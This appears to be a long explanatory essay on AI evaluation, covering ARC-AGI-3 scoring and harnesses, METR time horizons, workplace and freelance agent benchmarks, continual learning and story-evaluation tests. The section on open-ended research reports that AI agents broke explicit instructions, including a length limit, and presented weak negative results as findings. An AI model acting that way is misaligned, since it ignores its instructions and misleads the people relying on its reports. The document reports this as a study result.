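ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The available actions depend on the game and can include up to five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to reply. It has to find out what the keys do, which object it controls and what counts as winning.

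Each game has several levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 in the 25 public games. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

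Another 110 games are not public. The foundation uses 55 of them to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. All 110 are harder than the public games and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help models less than practice did with the grid puzzles.

### How a game is scored

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the number of actions the model took. The score for a completed level is:

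$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An uncompleted level scores zero. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132 per cent, but the paper elsewhere gives the maximum as 115 per cent. *VISTA* (2026) confirms that the official scorer applies the cap after squaring.

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 actions. The baseline is 20. A model that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is 4 per cent. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score, however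 long it takes.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the player completes the first $k$, the score is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

If a model completes three of five levels with scores of 1.15, 1 and 0.25, its weighted total is 1.15 + 2 + 0.75 = 3.9. Dividing by 15 gives 26 per cent. Anyone who completes only three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent, however quickly they do it. The overall result is the average over all games.

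In a six-level game, the tutorial is worth 1/21 of the score, or 4.8 per cent. A model that completes only tutorials could therefore score 0.5 per cent overall by finishing one in ten at human speed, or by finishing all of them with about three times as many actions as people need.

### "Humans solve 100%" and the average tester's 48%

The announcement compared "Humans score 100%" with 0.26 per cent for frontier AI, but the two figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The 100 per cent therefore means that people can solve every game, though up to eight of the ten may have failed any given one.

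OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of human play that the average tester scored 48 per cent under the scoring method used for models.

The invented level above shows how both figures can be right. The five people who completed it would score 115, 115, 100, 64 and 25 per cent, and the other five would score zero. The average across all ten is 42 per cent, even though people can solve the level. About half of those who finish will usually score below 100 per cent, because the baseline is the median for that group.

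Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90 per cent is therefore probably wrong on this scale. A model that scores 50 per cent does about as well as an average first-time player, and one that scores 100 per cent does much better.

The foundation has also changed how it scores the test. Under the March 2026 rules, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, and a model got no credit for beating it. The April revision raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25 to 0.50 per cent, which is still close to zero.

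### Three ways the models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the benchmark. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model worked out what an action did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the container, and by step 6 that another applied the paint. It never combined these observations into a plan, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, but then pursued the wrong goal and treated a meaningless change in the top row as progress.

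The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. "The central object might be the ball", it wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In other attempts, models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. They wasted actions testing the rules of the other game, though an analogy can be a useful first guess. This is negative transfer during the test itself, much like adding in base 10 when the question asks for base 9.

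Completing one level is weak evidence that a model understands a game, because models sometimes won a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. In ar25, it worked out the mirrored movement on the first level and discovered a new mechanic on the second, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

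The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a wrong theory and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea but didn't stick with it. In the game ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then went back to guessing that the game was Tetris, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct, because its reasoning came from a separate test mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

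### Memory and the harness

Forgetting may explain some of this indecision. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent and found two problems in the official harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn, though it could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early observations.

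OpenAI replaced these with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and compaction summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

ARC Prize used a plain harness to give every company's model the same conditions and to keep out help that people had designed for particular games. Earlier tests had shown how much such help can distort a score. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, the model scored zero with or without that harness.

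Retained reasoning is a different kind of help, because it gives the model no information about the games beyond what it worked out itself. Chollet made much the same distinction in his reply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and costs. People who play the games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the old harness put the models at a disadvantage.

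GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 per cent came from the public games, which are easier than the private games used for Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2 per cent. OpenAI's result therefore did not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was better.

Researchers also disagree about whether the models perceive the games well enough to play them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation had concluded from the Duke test that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 could play from the same text grids once it had the right strategy. But the test shows only that the model could perceive well enough for some games with help, and a harness that supplies a strategy may also direct the model to the relevant details.

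### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

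| Reasoning effort | Standard: score (%) | Provider Adapter: score (%) | Standard: cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter: cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. It also tests whether a model can pick out what it will need later and write it down. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what customers can get from the model, since they can use the same features. Neither score measures the weights alone, because every test needs software to decide what the model sees.

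With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" switches off private reasoning, there was little reasoning to retain, and the gain probably came from a better record of the game. The lack of private reasoning might also explain why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness, since the model may put more of its thinking into the notes it carries forward. ARC Prize has not tested either explanation.

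News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement. Both are official scores without a Provider Adapter.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
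|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games.

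By the benchmark's measure, Astra learns from less experience than a typical person, but the comparison leaves out computing costs. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Astra's notes suggest how it avoided the earlier failures. It recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms. Opus 4.7 had noticed individual effects in cd82 but hadn't turned them into a plan like this. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game tu93, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it met them. The human testers couldn't run code, so their results can't be compared with Astra's on that test.

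Astra probably hadn't memorised solutions, because the games were hidden. It may still have practised on similar games, as ARC Prize suspects earlier models did with the grid puzzles, and outsiders can't check its training data. But a model that had only learned a fixed strategy for one kind of game should have struggled with 55 games with different mechanics.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't call it AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win. An unfamiliar job might have no clear goal, and the same action might not always have the same effect.

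### The 2026 competitions

Small open models can also play the games, with suitable software around them. ARC Prize describes the three entries that led the ARC-AGI-3 competition at the end of June 2026. The best, from Tufa Labs, used a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. The model writes and runs short Python programs during the game, and can view the board as an image, as text or one region at a time. The team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. They credited their gains to better base models and the use of images, which somewhat supports the argument about perception. The other two entries showed images to a Gemma model with 31 billion weights, which chose its next actions directly.

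The final results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. Chen's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the winning ARC-AGI-2 score and the number of teams above 85 per cent. It also puts Chen second in ARC-AGI-3, 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs, which would be 71.16 per cent.

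Faisal also gives scores for newer commercial models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The model scored 100 per cent with a Provider Adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2 per cent. These scores come from Faisal's report alone; neither the press release nor IBTimes UK mentions them.

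Tufa Labs' 72.56 per cent is close to the commercial models' Standard scores, but the two results measure different things. Its system played a different set of hidden games, and the team had months to adapt it to this kind of game. The Standard harness is meant to test models that nobody has prepared for the benchmark.

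## Do test scores carry over to real work and lasting learning?

Most paid work ends with a client or manager deciding whether to accept the result, rather than with a score as in a game. Several groups now test models on tasks closer to paid work, and success rates there are often far below those on exams and contests. Employees also usually get better at their work over months, but a language model in ordinary use starts every new task with the same weights.

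### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

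METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

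$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h / 4^{1/\beta}$.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Those estimates imply a very shallow curve, with a $\beta$ of about 0.58. With a $\beta$ of 2, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time might be quite useful to someone who can check every result, but the 80% figure or something stricter is a better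 guide when checking isn't possible.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it will be for a model.

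### How much the horizons can tell us

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few long tasks.

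The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

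A tenfold increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allows the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve instead of assuming a straight line. Across 228 tasks and 26 systems, tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

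These results all come from one family of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### The same models at the office

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs and editing files. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

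Those are large gains in seven months, but the rates are lower than METR's horizons would suggest. In his commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

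Some of that gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR's human testers start without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. His comparison also relies on extrapolated time horizons, because METR's tasks were too short to measure the newest models.

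The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions a problem with the office figures, which is that staff may give models different tasks as the models improve. If the new tasks are harder, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. Such records are a better measure of how useful agents are at one company than of how fast the models improve.

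### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. It includes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they took more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of over 25 hours each (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*).

An agent has to produce the whole deliverable, such as a finished animation, and people compare it with a paid professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives these scores from July 2026.

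| System | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch, October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, but Fable 5's work fell short of the professional's on about five projects in six. Many of the fields require skills that can't be learned from text alone, such as judging how a three-dimensional model looks from several sides. We can't tell from a low score whether a model lacked the skill, had unsuitable software or made one mistake that spoiled a mostly good result.

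A high score wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and collected the files.

### Full and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can do long office tasks on a desktop computer. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes workflows that run across several applications, often with specialised software, so a mistake in one program can cause problems later in another.

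Each task $i$ receives a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the two ways of combining the scores of $N$ tasks:

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ is 1 for a perfect score and 0 otherwise. An agent that scores 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 on four tasks has a partial score of 60 per cent but a binary score of 25 per cent, because it finished only one task.

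Real results show the same gap. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 53.3 per cent partial and 21.2 per cent binary completion for Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion weights. The model therefore earned an average of about 41 per cent of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. A smaller version scored 48.4 per cent partial and 18.5 per cent binary completion.

Which number is more informative depends on the work. A half-sorted folder of receipts saves somebody time, but finding and correcting one wrong amount in an expense claim may take longer than preparing the claim from scratch. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents' failures on OSWorld 2.0 include losing track of constraints, mishandling information gathered during the task and not verifying results. A shorter test would give an agent fewer opportunities to make these mistakes.

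### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics cards for experiments and access to the web, but could not look up the unpublished answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

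The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated. They presented the weak negative results as findings.

The agents sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. They also broke explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit.

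Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar results, so the failure doesn't seem to come from one model or its software. Both models have successors that might do better.

METR's newer tests also include work that calls for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published these results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been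 clearly below it.

### Jagged ability

Researchers call a model's ability "jagged" when it succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at tasks they find easy. For example, according to a comment on METR's results, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those that take 2 to 4 hours, and it failed some that take less than a minute. The curve fitted to the results predicts 53 to 63 per cent for the 2-to-4-hour group. There were few long tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference.

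Results are similarly uneven within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for research infrastructure. A newer model can even get worse at something simple. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the commentator Zvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems while struggling to understand what the user wanted.

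Training is one likely cause of the gap between test scores and real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on answers that can be checked automatically. If skills transferred freely, that training should have improved judgement and planning by similar amounts. The rejected research papers suggest that it hasn't, which agrees with experiments on smaller models that found limited transfer to very different tasks.

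There is evidence against the picture of isolated peaks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-only workplace tasks. They found that models mostly improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups. Models could improve this way and still be better at some tasks than others. The study also left out work such as animation and building design, which makes up much of the Remote Labor Index.

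Models also look jagged because we compare them with people. A task can take people a long time because they type slowly or have limited memory. A model with different limits would look uneven by comparison, even if its own abilities varied smoothly. This explains why a model can easily do some tasks that take people a long time, but it is a weaker explanation for why an agent ignores a page limit.

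### What a model keeps after a job

As METR's comparison with a new employee suggests, all these tests leave out what people learn by staying in a job, such as which files are out of date, how a particular client likes to receive work and which shortcuts cause trouble. A deployed model's weights are normally fixed, so it can retain this knowledge only as text that the surrounding software saves and puts in a later prompt.

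The simplest form of memory is a file of notes that the model writes in one session and reads in the next. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages that match the current request and adds them to the prompt. Summaries shorten a long record so that the important parts fit in the prompt. Each method leaves the model's weights unchanged and relies on in-context learning.

Language models have access to much finer detail about text in the prompt than about text from training. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the two for Llama 3. The model's 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. While reading a prompt, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed, and likened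 what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection. The comparison measures storage rather than understanding, but it helps explain why a model can quote a contract in its prompt and only vaguely remember one from pretraining.

Notes are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to a new student who has never played. He argues that nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. The analogy doesn't apply well to a model that already learned the basic skill in pretraining, but it fits cases where the model would need practice to learn a new one.

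### Catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills over time while keeping the old ones. One way to do this is to update a model's weights after each job, but a neural network that trains only on new material may lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it on adding two. It rapidly lost the ability to do the first set of sums.

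It happens because tasks share weights. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ be the model's error on old and new material, and $\eta$ the learning rate. A small training step on the new material changes the old error by approximately:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The gradient of each task's error, written $\nabla L$, points in the direction in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on the new task also reduces the old error, which is positive transfer. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero. If they point in opposing directions, the same training process raises the old error and the model starts to forget.

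Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, so that each training step also reduces error on the old ones. This works in a laboratory with the original training data and time for a long run. It is much harder on the job, where an agent has only a handful of recent examples and often no reliable way to tell whether its work was good. A separate set of weights for every customer would be expensive, and a shared set could leak one customer's secrets to another. Developers would also have to keep repeating their safety tests, because the model would keep changing after they tested it.

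### Attempts to make weights learn continually

Some recent methods greatly reduce forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model that has a large bank of memory slots but reads only a few for each token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots it read much more often for those facts than for ordinary text. They then retested it on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 11 per cent with this method, 71 per cent with LoRA, the small add-on described earlier, and 89 per cent when they trained all the weights. The model learned the new facts equally well in all three cases.

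Remembering a fact is also easier than using it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage after training on it, without the passage in the prompt. The model answered 32.7 per cent correctly before training, and training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5 per cent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better training material for itself, such as a list of the passage's implications. Training on that material raised the score to 47.0 per cent. However, when the model was trained on a series of passages, its performance on the earlier ones declined.

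A method from early 2026 keeps the training closer to the model's existing behaviour. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues gave one copy of a model a worked example in its prompt, then used that copy to teach a second copy that didn't have the example. The second copy learned from its own attempts instead of imitating someone else's text, and it learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting, as it did in the mathematics experiments.

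These experiments involve a limited number of facts or skills. None followed an agent through months of varied work in which it would have to decide what was worth learning.

### Do models need too many examples?

Patel, Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, all argued in 2025 that current models learn less efficiently than people. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of language, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many.

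Sutskever is mainly concerned that models generalise much worse than people despite training on so much data. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that developers design reinforcement learning with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score so well on tests and then repeat simple mistakes at work.

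Karpathy adds that reinforcement learning makes poor use of experience. A model may work through a long solution and then receive a single number for the result. As the calculation for GRPO showed, each correct attempt gets one positive value, so training reinforces every step in it, including those that didn't help. He described this as "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution to work out which steps had helped.

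One reply is that the comparison leaves out human evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining may correspond to evolution as well as to childhood. Karpathy himself calls pretraining a crude version of evolution. Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for human abilities in vision and movement but doubts that it explains those in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically. The human genome also can hold less than a gigabyte of information, far too little for a large store of facts. Much of what evolution supplied was therefore probably a good way of learning, which the critics say models lack.

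In-context learning is a stronger reply, because it can be very fast. When its software kept its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of games it had never seen. In the reversal experiments, models also handled reversed facts far better from the prompt than from their weights. So the argument holds much better for learning in the weights than for learning in the prompt, and critics who count only training examples leave out how deployed models do most of their learning.

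It is harder to say whether external memory is enough for a job. The research agents had room for notes, plenty of unused budget and repeated criticism of their drafts, yet they didn't change their approach. More memory alone would probably not have fixed that. But a bookkeeping agent might need little more than an accurate list of a client's habits.

METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index can't show whether agents learn from one job to the next, because an agent starts each task without experience of the previous ones. To test this, researchers would have to give people and agents the same series of related jobs, with the same feedback, and compare their performance on the tenth job with their performance on the first. They could measure how much of any improvement came from memory by running the agents with and without their saved notes.

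## How is machine storytelling tested?

Stories are harder to score than algebra answers, which a program can check, or finished animations, which a reviewer can compare with a professional's version. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) points out that there is no single correct way to tell a story. Two good stories on the same subject may hardly share a sentence, so comparing a model's story with a reference text reveals little about its quality.

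Researchers use stories as a test because writing a good one combines several abilities. The writer has to devise a plot, give characters believable motives, know something about how people and objects behave, and keep all of this consistent over many pages. Storytelling could also provide evidence of far transfer, for example if a model began to write better fiction after further training only on mathematics. Testing this would require a reliable way to score stories.

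Mostafazadeh and colleagues avoided that problem in 2016 with the Story Cloze Test. It gives a program the first four sentences of an everyday story and two possible endings, and the program has to pick the sensible one. Scoring is easy because one ending is right, but the program doesn't write anything. Researchers later found that a program could often choose correctly without reading the story, because the right and wrong endings differed in style.

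Mark Riedl proposed a test called Lovelace 2.0 in 2014. A human judge asks a program for a creative work that meets certain conditions, such as a story that includes an alien abduction and a talking cat. The program passes if the judge is satisfied and a referee agrees that the request was reasonable for an average person.

An odd request also makes it harder for a model to reuse a story from its training data. For that reason, *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) asked models and people to describe a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel.

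### A checklist for expert readers

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which measures creativity in people, into a test for stories called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Eight professionals and students of creative writing proposed 126 measures of a good story, which the researchers grouped into 14 yes-or-no questions.

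Five tests cover fluency, such as whether the ending feels earned. Three cover flexibility, such as whether the plot has turns that are surprising and appropriate. Three cover originality, such as whether the story avoids clichés, and the last three cover elaboration, such as whether the story has a meaning below the surface. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

To test the checklist, the researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-4 summarise each plot in one sentence. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from each summary, about as long as the original. Three experts from a new group of ten judged each story and gave a written reason for each answer.

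The researchers measured agreement between the experts with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two experts gave the same answer, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa averaged 0.41 for a single test. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean that two experts agreed about 70 per cent of the time. They agreed better on the total number of tests passed, where the correlation was 0.69, so the total is more reliable than any single answer.

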